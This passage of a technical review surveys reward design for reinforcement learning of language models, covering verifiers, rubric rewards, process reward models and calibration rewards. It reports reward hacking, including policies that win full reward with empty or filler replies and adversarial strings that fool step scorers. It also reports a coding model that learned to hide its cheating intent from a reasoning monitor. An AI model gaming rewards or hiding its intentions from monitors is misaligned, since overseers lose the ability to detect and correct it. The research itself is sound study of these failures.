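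These results seem to conflict with Huang's, in which Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4 per cent of the empty symbols. The prompts may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues found that judges were much harder to fool when the prompt left out the question. Huang and colleagues left it out when they measured the accuracy of untrained models, and their prompt also included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. If they used the same prompt for the attacks, their judges had two protections that Zhao's lacked. One guess is that a judge that sees the question solves it, then compares its own solution with the reference and overlooks the empty reply.

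The prompt could also be part of the reason Huang's fine-tuned verifier failed in training. The prompts included the question for all fine-tuned verifiers but not for untrained ones. This can't be the whole reason, because xVerify's prompt also included the question.

Zhao and colleagues fixed this weakness by adding training data. They started with 160,000 examples of responses with verdicts and added 20,000 replies labelled as wrong. Each added reply was only the first sentence of a model-written solution, which typically restates the task and contains no answer. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the combined data accepted almost none of the ten test replies, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Its verdicts still agreed closely with people's on 500 ordinary responses, so it had not just learned to reject more.

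Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority among several of its verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse. The repaired model learned to state its verdict directly, as xVerify does, so the two papers give similar practical advice. But testing a fixed list of bad replies can miss others. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated search that found other short strings with false-positive rates above 90 per cent on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat these rates as an upper bound, because a policy may never produce those strings.

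### When the answer is hard to match

Whether a model-based verifier is worth these risks depends on the kind of answers it must check. If nearly all of them are whole numbers, a rule-based checker makes few mistakes that a language model could correct. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested the opposite case in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They built the Principia Collection, about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. A rule-based checker can fail on such answers for trivial reasons. In one case, it treated two identical infinite products as different because one was indexed by n and the other by m, and because the reference answer included a few introductory words.

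They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepScaleR, where most answers are short, and on the Principia Collection, with three different verifiers. The table shows the model's average score across several benchmarks, which was 13.31 before training:

| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.93 | 9.54 |
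| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of verifier made a difference of less than 2 points on DeepScaleR but more than 22 on the Principia Collection. With Math-Verify, the policy learned little from the Principia Collection, probably because so many correct answers received no reward. With GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the Principia Collection's harder answers gave slightly better results than DeepScaleR did, even though the reference answers were the majority vote among eight attempts by GPT-OSS-120B.

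The result for general-verifier is stranger, because the policy ended up worse than it began. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training. Their own benchmark of verifiers suggests a more specific explanation. They sampled 200 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, half in each direction, and had two people judge each one. The annotators agreed on 168, which became the benchmark:

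| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 6.0% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 93.2% |
| CompassVerifier, 7B | 88.7% | 93.8% | 80.0% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 91.7% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 97.2% | 92.0% |
| o3 | 94.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

CompassVerifier is another family of models fine-tuned to check answers. Aggarwal and colleagues say that the fine-tuned verifiers did worse than general models mainly because of low recall. This is true of CompassVerifier, but general-verifier had high recall and the lowest precision of any language model in the table. About one in six answers it accepted was wrong. Even so, its error rates on these difficult cases leave J far above zero, and random errors at those rates should only have slowed the policy's learning. The policy's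 fall below its starting score looks more like the result of learning to trigger false positives. Zhao and colleagues found that general-verifier accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8 per cent of MATH problems.

Yet the same verifier had helped Huang's policy on the science questions. There it judged only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and the dataset came from the researchers who built general-verifier. Both differences might make an exploit less likely, though they wouldn't necessarily prevent one. Developers evidently need to retest a verifier that works on one dataset before using it on another.

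Math-Verify's 6 per cent agreement rate does not measure its general accuracy, because the benchmark contains only answers on which it disagreed with o3. Whenever o3 was right, Math-Verify was wrong, so the two agreement rates add up to 100 per cent. The benchmark does add to Ray's evidence of false positives, since Math-Verify's precision implies that 88 of the 93 answers it accepted were wrong. Rule-based checkers had almost perfect precision on Huang's simpler answers, but this may not hold for matrices and piecewise functions.

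Benchmarks like this one also test verifiers on answers that aren't meant to deceive them. Huang's fine-tuned verifier improved on such a test but then failed when used in reinforcement learning. A developer choosing a verifier therefore needs to know both its accuracy on ordinary answers and its false-positive rate on worthless ones.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

A request for medical advice has no single right answer to compare with. For such tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet, and have a language model judge the response against it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

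reward = Σⱼ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. The researchers used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the reference, the formula reduces to the ordinary RLVR reward.

Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain. The rubric might contain four weighted criteria: the response tells the user to call an ambulance (1.0), explains that this could be a heart attack (0.7), suggests noting when the pain began (0.3) and does not advise waiting to see whether it passes (0.9). The weights add up to 2.9. A response that meets every criterion except the first scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. A response that meets only the first and last criteria also scores 0.66.

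In a variant that avoids the fixed sum, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked best overall. Policies trained this way had relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond over policies trained on a judge's rating without a rubric. HealthBench is a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A generic rubric used for every prompt did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

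A smaller experiment, tested on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, separates the effect of the rubric from that of a reference answer:

| What the judge's rating was based on | Score |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

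Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though they describe it as clearly better. The reference answer alone provided about two thirds of the total improvement. Rubrics add something to a good reference answer, and a model given such an answer can apparently write rubrics about as useful as those written by people.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench results. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes could therefore have received high rewards and high HealthBench scores. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement because those questions have an answer key, but it was much smaller.

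### Why a stronger judge is not enough

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a rubric reward comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies then judged the same responses against the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of the medical criteria and 76 per cent of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92 per cent of both.

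With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. The researchers examined the criteria that the judge newly marked as met at each checkpoint. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

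This casts some doubt on the HealthBench gains reported by Gunjal and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini as their judge. However, in their best method the judge gave one overall rating, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues tested separate verdicts on each criterion.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes in similar numbers. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, such as giving a drug's dose when the rubric required both the dose and the side effects. They also gave credit for points that the response only implied, and for points that were on the right topic but did not meet the criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

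A panel of three large models is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same responses were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to behave as though it had the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference stopped shrinking within about 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training reward kept rising until the end of training.

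A larger problem remained with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, because the panel's preference reversed when it judged without the rubrics. The three models on the panel preferred the trained medical policy to the untrained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

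Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, which gave about 90 per cent of their weight to things a response should include and less than 9 per cent to avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is far easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer can be wrong or bloated. The policy responded by writing longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false, but even a judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would reward these answers.

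A better judge reduced the harm. In medicine, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. The panel's judgements without a rubric come only from language models, which may share blind spots, and the researchers ran each configuration once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity among the biases that policies exploit in language-model judges, but a preference for longer text can't explain the panel's verdict, because the panel preferred the shorter answers.

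Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether different rubrics would have prevented the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) partly tested this, and its evidence suggests that the weighted sum was a cause. In its medical experiments too, trained policies met more of the rubric than the untrained model did, but their answers were less appropriate by physicians' criteria. In one response, the advice to call the emergency services appeared only after 2,165 characters. As in the chest-pain example, points for extra advice can make up for missing the most important decision. Grouping the criteria so that a response had to meet them together, without changing their wording, recovered a third of the lost quality, while shortening the answers recovered almost none.

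Another remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), scores the responses to a prompt on a random subset of its criteria and draws a new subset at each training step. A policy then can't rely on one template that satisfies the full list, which makes a fixed rubric harder to exploit. But every subset still comes from the original list, so the method can't penalise an error that no criterion covers.

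## What a reward for the final answer leaves out

Even a perfect checker, which gives 1 to every response with a correct final answer and 0 to all others, doesn't show which steps of a solution were good, whether the reasoning supports the answer, or how confident the model had reason to be. Developers have tried to add each of these to the reward, but these additions bring back some of the problems of learned reward models.

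### Labels for individual steps

If a model makes its only mistake in the eighth of ten steps, training on an outcome reward makes all ten steps less probable. Over many samples, the probability of the first seven should recover because they also appear in successful solutions, but on a hard problem there may be almost no successful solutions. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step separately, so it can credit the first seven.

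Uesato and colleagues had found that PRMs and ORMs led to similar final-answer accuracy on school arithmetic. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with models based on GPT-4, the harder MATH problems and far more labels. Hired workers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as valid but unhelpful ones. The workers knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution. The researchers used labels only up to the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. It includes 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, so the researchers tested on the remaining 500, now known as MATH-500.

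To get more from each label, "Let's Verify Step by Step" mostly showed workers solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must be mistaken about at least one step of such a solution. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

The PRM's score for a whole solution is the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and lowering one to 0.2 reduces the product to 0.17. The product also slightly penalises longer solutions, since thirty steps at 0.98 give 0.55. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference.

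When the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time. The ORM did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, although its training set was about ten times as large. Lightman and colleagues also tested both on recent exam questions that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Most common answer |
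|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The ORM beat voting only on the AMC, a mathematics competition.

Because the two reward models had different training data, the researchers ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. The small reward models were all trained on the same solutions. Those trained on step labels did best, followed by those trained on a single verdict per solution from the large PRM, and then those trained on the answer key. The large PRM can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, which explains why its verdicts worked better than the answer key. Step labels presumably helped further because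 they show where the first mistake is.

Lightman and colleagues think Uesato's result differed from theirs mainly because that study used less process supervision. Their experiments kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, so they show that training on step labels makes a reward model better at evaluating finished solutions. They don't show that a policy learns more from step labels.

### Turning outcome labels into step labels

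Paying people to label every step of a solution is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically. From each step, a language model finishes the solution several times, and the final answers are checked. The step's soft label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, while its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes 8 dozen cookies for 16 people. One solution includes the step "8 × 12 = 96", and all eight continuations from there reach the right answer, 6, so the step's soft and hard labels are both 1. Another solution includes the step "8 / 16 = 0.5". Seven of its continuations give 0.5 as the answer, while one adds the missing conversion and reaches 6. The soft label is 0.125, but the hard label is 1, the same as for the correct step.

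Hard labels therefore mark more faulty steps as correct as the number of continuations grows. If a model recovers from a mistake 10 per cent of the time, the chance that the faulty step gets a hard label of 1 is 34 per cent with four continuations and 57 per cent with eight. Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with their own judgements on 160 steps and found that agreement was 86 per cent with four continuations and lower with more. They still used eight continuations and hard labels in the main experiments, because reward models trained on soft labels did about as well.

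Like the score of a token-by-token ORM, the soft label estimates a particular model's chance of success from a given point, but it is based on several continuations of each step instead of one. Both targets measure how promising a step is, whereas Lightman's workers judged whether it was correct. The two can differ because a strong model may recover from an incorrect step, and a weak one may fail after a correct step.

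Wang and colleagues then used the PRM in reinforcement learning, giving a reward at the end of every step. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 77.9 to 84.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent on MATH. When an ORM supplied the reward, the same model reached 81.8 and 31.3 per cent. Both rewards came from learned models and neither run used the answer key directly, so the comparison doesn't show that step scores are a better reward than checking the final answer against the key.

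The PRM also became less useful as the policy improved. Before reinforcement learning, using the PRM to select among 256 solutions scored 37.3 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 35.1 per cent for voting. After reinforcement learning, it scored 41.1 per cent, below the 42.3 per cent for voting.

Sampling new continuations from every step whenever the policy changes would take an enormous amount of computation. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids this by training a language model on outcome labels alone and reading step scores from its probabilities. The score of each token is

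β · log [ π_φ(token) / π_ref(token) ]

where π_φ is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference model. The scores add up to a score for the whole response, which training raises for correct responses and lowers for incorrect ones. If three steps score 0.4, 0.3 and −1.5, the total is −0.8, which corresponds to a 31 per cent chance of being correct, and the third step gets the blame. Adding real step labels to the training data did not improve these models further.

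PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this to reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PRIME derives the step rewards during training from outcome labels on the policy's own responses, then combines them with the outcome reward. The scoring model can therefore adapt as the policy changes. But an outcome label constrains only the total, and many ways of dividing −0.8 among three steps fit it equally well. The model assigns the penalty to the right step only if it has been trained on enough other responses that contain some of the same steps.

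### Policies that exploit step scores

A PRM is a learned reward model, and a policy can exploit it. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with a PRM's scores as the only reward. With a PRM from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. With a PRM from the Qwen family, the policy learned to reply to every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Its reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and its accuracy fell to zero.

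The reply contains no mathematical error. The Qwen PRM checks for the first wrong step, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward, so a response with no claims could get the full reward. The policy trained on Skywork's scores wrote elaborate but wrong solutions instead. When the researchers reworded these without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so about 43 per cent of the increase from training depended on wording.

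These problems were far too hard for such a small policy, so it was unlikely to get better at solving them and could more easily raise its reward in other ways. The experiment still shows that a reward model can pass an audit and still fail in training. Before the reinforcement learning runs, Tiwari and colleagues had searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. The search succeeded against the small Skywork PRM, raising its average score on unseen problems from 0.305 to 0.924, but failed against the Qwen PRM. In training, however, the Qwen PRM failed faster than the Skywork PRM. The policy exploited it with a reply that the search could not have found, because the search only added tokens to existing solutions.

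Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, compared a PRM with a checker as the reward on easier problems. They also tested a combination that uses the checker whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers and turns to the PRM only when every response fails. In those groups the checker gives no signal at all. At the start of training, they made up 45.6 per cent of the MATH prompts for the smaller policy. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training:

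| Policy size | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Checker | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 |
| 1.5 billion | PRM | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 |
| 1.5 billion | VeriGate | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.71 |
| 7 billion | Checker | 92.33 | 61.67 | 42.17 |
| 7 billion | PRM | 92.00 | 61.00 | 40.96 |
| 7 billion | VeriGate | 92.33 | 62.33 | 45.78 |

Replacing the checker with the PRM badly hurt the smaller policy but did little harm to the larger one, so the 40-point difference on GSM8K is not a general estimate of the damage. Combining the two did at least as well as the checker alone in all these tests. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of 20 and 12 per cent over the checker, but these are averages of relative gains, which look large when the starting score is low. The average score across their six benchmarks rose by 3.0 points for the smaller policy and 1.6 for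 the larger.

VeriGate also gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, then normalises these sums within the group, as GRPO does with rewards. A trick that raises every score by the same amount therefore gives no advantage, but one that appears in only some responses can still be rewarded. Summing scores also rewards padding, since ten unnecessary but harmless steps that score 0.9 each add 9 to the total. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a method called PURE, which prevents this padding by using the lowest step score instead of the sum. Tiwari's Qwen run shows that the lowest score can be exploited too when it is the whole reward. PURE combines it with the outcome reward, which an empty reply can't get.

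Agents that take many actions to complete a task have the same problem. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising during training while the success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would reveal the exploitation, but their scores rose together.

A program can check steps in place of a learned judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes this approach for systems built from defined operations, each of which declares its input and output types. The program can verify these declarations at every step without labels. For example, it can confirm that a step returned a list of dates, but not that the list contains the right dates or that the task needed one.

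Liu and colleagues conclude from existing comparisons that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at selecting solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear and outcome rewards sometimes do better.

### When the reasoning is the answer

A mathematical proof is graded on its argument and may have no final answer to match. Lean can check formal proofs, but most mathematicians write theirs in ordinary prose. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a language model to grade these prose proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor gaps gets 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

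DeepSeek first rewarded a proof-grading model for matching experts' grades. This reward depended only on the grade, which is itself an outcome, so the grader could be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right grade while describing errors that weren't there. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported errors were real. DeepSeek then used the grader to reward a proof-writing model, which was also rewarded for assessing its own proofs accurately. The resulting system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

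The grader works without a reference proof, so it is a reward model and can be exploited like one. DeepSeek partly addressed this by retraining the grader on new proofs that were hard to grade, which takes a lot of computation.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measures what happens to the reasons models give when the reward ignores them. The models read a request, such as a software agent's attempt to send data, decide whether the access rules allow it and cite the features of the request that determined the decision. A program can work out exactly which features matter, because the rules are explicit and there are only 124,416 possible requests. The exact reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a set of features sufficient to determine the decision that the explanation cites. If two features determine a decision, an explanation gets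 a reward of 1 for citing only those two. An explanation that cites eight features, including those two, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, for a reward of 0.4.

The researchers first compared pairs of explanations before training. A reward for the decision alone preferred the worse explanation 50.4 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. This follows almost by definition, because two explanations of the same correct decision tie. The training runs are more informative. A model with 4 billion parameters started with an average score of 0.731 for its explanations and trained for 150 steps:

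| Reward | Final score for explanations | Steps without a learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score, two runs | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Right decision only | 0.714 | 137 |
| Whether the cited features suffice, two runs | 0.667 and 0.639 | 68 and 51 |

The model already made nearly all the decisions correctly, so the outcome reward was almost always 1 and the model learned almost nothing from it. The fall from 0.731 to 0.714 is within the margin of error. The explanations got clearly worse when the reward tested only whether the cited features were sufficient. Citing nearly everything always passes that test, and the policies learned to cite more features than before. An incomplete reward for reasons was thus more harmful here than no reward for reasons. The harm also appeared in a second implementation but was much smaller.

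Outcome rewards can improve reasoning when the answer depends on it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to judge whether solutions were correct, with a reward only for the final verdict. The model also got better at judging individual steps. If a model can't reach the right verdict without finding the faulty step, rewarding the verdict also rewards finding that step. The access decisions were too easy for the reward to have this effect.

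### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and someone asks it for a stranger's birthday. A random guess is right about once in 365 times, so its expected reward is about 1/365, while "I don't know" always gets 0. Guessing therefore gets more reward on average than abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right.

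GRPO makes the difference between a correct guess and an abstention large. If seven responses in a group of eight abstain and the eighth guesses correctly, the guess has an advantage of 2.65 and each abstention has −0.38. A wrong guess in place of one of the abstentions would also have received −0.38, so the policy gains nothing by abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks have this flaw and that it helps to explain why models state falsehoods confidently. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and scoring accordingly. A right answer gets 1, an abstention gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −t / (1 − t). If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

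p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 90 per cent likely to be right expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 from answering, while one that is 60 per cent likely expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and should abstain.

The proposal concerns benchmarks, but a developer could use the same formula as a reward. This might be risky early in training. Under a 75 per cent threshold, a policy that solves 10 per cent of its problems would score best by abstaining on nearly all of them, and it would then have few successes to learn from.

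Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called RLCR, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = z − (q − z)²

The squared term is the loss that Cobbe and colleagues used to train their ORM. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. With p = 0.7, a stated confidence of 100 per cent gives an average reward of 0.40, while a stated confidence of 70 per cent gives 0.49.

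The formula also preserves the incentive to be right, because the best attainable reward, p², rises with p. With the squared term alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Replacing the squared term with a logarithmic score, another standard measure of calibration, creates a similar problem. A model that had an even chance of being right and accurately reported 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 it would earn for a deliberate mistake with zero confidence.

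Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training on right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it without reducing accuracy. Unlike rewards for steps or proofs, RLCR needs no labels beyond the checker's. The checker still has to be accurate, because a checker that rejects correct answers would teach the model to understate its confidence.

### The case for leaving the reasoning alone

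Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding each reasoning step would make models safer because it encourages reasoning that people have approved. They wrote that such reasoning is easier to understand than whatever reasoning happens to produce right answers.

The main argument against grading a model's written reasoning is that overseers use it to detect misbehaviour. A coding model that plans to rewrite a test may say so in its reasoning before it acts. If a grader penalises such statements, the model can avoid the penalty by abandoning the plan or by no longer writing it down, and the reward may be the same in both cases. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding model when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With enough training, the model still cheated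 often but no longer revealed its intention, so the monitor missed the cheating.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes how a model writes its answers may also change how it reasons.

Both positions are easier to reconcile if the model's private working and its finished solution are separate texts. A developer can then grade every line of the finished proof, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* does, without rewarding or penalizing the notes that preceded it. The step scores from PRMs are harder to fit into this division because they are most useful on long working, which is also where an overseer would look for signs of cheating.

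## Direct comparisons of reward models and verifiers

When a training problem comes with an answer key, a developer can reward the policy by checking its answer against the key, by scoring the answer with a reward model, or by combining the two. Researchers disagree about whether the reward model is still worth using when a key is available.

In a post on X in August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, criticised learned rewards and called RLHF barely reinforcement learning. He used the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which trained on whether it won its games. Karpathy argued that if its developers had instead asked people which of two board positions they preferred and trained the program on a model of those preferences, it would soon have found positions that the reward model scored too highly. He still considered RLHF useful for tasks such as summarising, where nobody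 can define winning.

Karpathy's argument was about preference reward models, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) extend it to ORMs in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. (This is not the Gao who ran the experiments with a gold reward model.) They point out that an ORM estimates whether an answer is correct, when the developer already has the exact verdict during training. The estimate also takes extra computation and gives the policy something to exploit, which is why DeepSeek left learned rewards out of R1's reasoning training.

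Some researchers argue that a pass or fail throws information away. *RLPR* (2025) gives the example of a question whose answer is 200, where a response of 199 is generally better than a response of 1, although both fail. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* that they built their reward model to provide feedback beyond the final answer. Two correct solutions can also differ in quality, because one may have reached the answer by luck.

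An ORM is trained on labels from an answer key, but it can still give a low score to a solution that reaches the correct answer by luck, because most solutions with similar steps reach wrong answers. The dispute is about whether this extra information outweighs the ORM's errors.

### Choosing solutions with an ORM

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind obtained the best-known result in favour of the reward model. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K by expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote 96 solutions to every training problem, then learned to imitate the ones the researchers selected. They ran five rounds and kept the best model.

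One selection rule kept solutions with the right final answer. Another took the solution with the highest ORM score, whether or not its answer was right. A third built each solution step by step, sampling 96 candidates for the next step and taking the one that a PRM scored highest. The starting point was either the pretrained model with five worked examples in its prompt or a copy fine-tuned on GSM8K's human-written solutions. The table gives the percentage of the 1,319 test problems that each model got wrong:

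| Starting model | Selection rule | Most probable answer | Most common of 96 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | No training | 54.3 | 41.4 |
| Prompted | Right answer | 36.4 | 23.8 |
| Prompted | ORM | 31.5 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuned | No further training | 41.1 | 22.3 |
| Fine-tuned | Right answer | 35.0 | 20.2 |
| Fine-tuned | ORM | 31.2 | 17.8 |
| Fine-tuned | PRM | 34.4 | 17.6 |

With the prompted model, selecting by ORM score reduced the error rate for the most probable answer by 4.9 points more than selecting by the answer key did. With the fine-tuned model, the difference was 3.8 points. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.8 points with this many test problems, so the choice of problems probably doesn't explain either gap.

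The answer-key rule differed between the two starting points. With the prompted model, it kept every correct solution, so an easy problem could contribute 90 solutions and a hard one only 2, whereas the ORM rule always kept one per problem. Part of the 4.9 points may come from the ORM rule's better balance across problems. With the fine-tuned model, the answer-key rule kept one correct solution per problem, chosen at random, so the 3.8 points are a better estimate of what the ORM contributed.

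Neither rule combined the two sources. A developer could combine them by discarding the solutions with wrong answers and taking the highest-scoring one that remains, much as Yang and colleagues did when they chose fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-Math.

### The effect on reasoning

For each model, Uesato and colleagues also had people check the reasoning in 200 solutions that reached the right answer. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained with the answer-key rule correctly answered 12, but its solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

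When training started from the prompted model, 12.4 per cent of the correct answers had faulty reasoning after training with the answer key, compared with 5.5 per cent after training with the ORM. (In both cases, an ORM also helped select the solution that people checked.) These figures are averages over two raters who often disagreed. At least one rater found a fault in 22.8 per cent of the solutions after training with the answer key and 8.4 per cent after training with the ORM. Both raters found a fault in only 2.1 and 2.6 per cent respectively, which slightly favours the answer key. The apparent improvement with the ORM comes entirely from solutions in which only one rater found a fault. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the averages were nearly the same, at 3.7 per cent with the answer key and 3.4 per cent with the ORM.

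To explain the ORM's success, the researchers compared its predictions on 162 solutions with people's judgements of each step and with the outcome labels it had been trained on. The predictions agreed with people's judgements 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77 per cent of the time. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step eight. The outcome label is 0 for all ten steps, while people mark only the first seven as correct. An ORM that gives the first seven steps high scores and the rest low ones agrees with people on every step, but with the outcome labels on only three.

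The researchers found similar agreement when they looked only at the last step, which suggests that the effect does not arise merely because an ORM can't predict at step two that a later step will fail. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the ORM than working out the final answer, so the ORM ends up checking the reasoning.

They warn that this may not happen in other domains. In school arithmetic, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so judging the steps gives nearly the same result as judging the answer. In other domains, bad behaviour may help produce a good outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings, and a model trained to predict those ratings would learn to reward manipulation. Even within mathematics, the benefit did not clearly carry over. On pre-algebra problems from MATH, all the trained models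 got 60 to 70 per cent wrong, with no visible trend by type of supervision.

### Adding learned scores to the answer check

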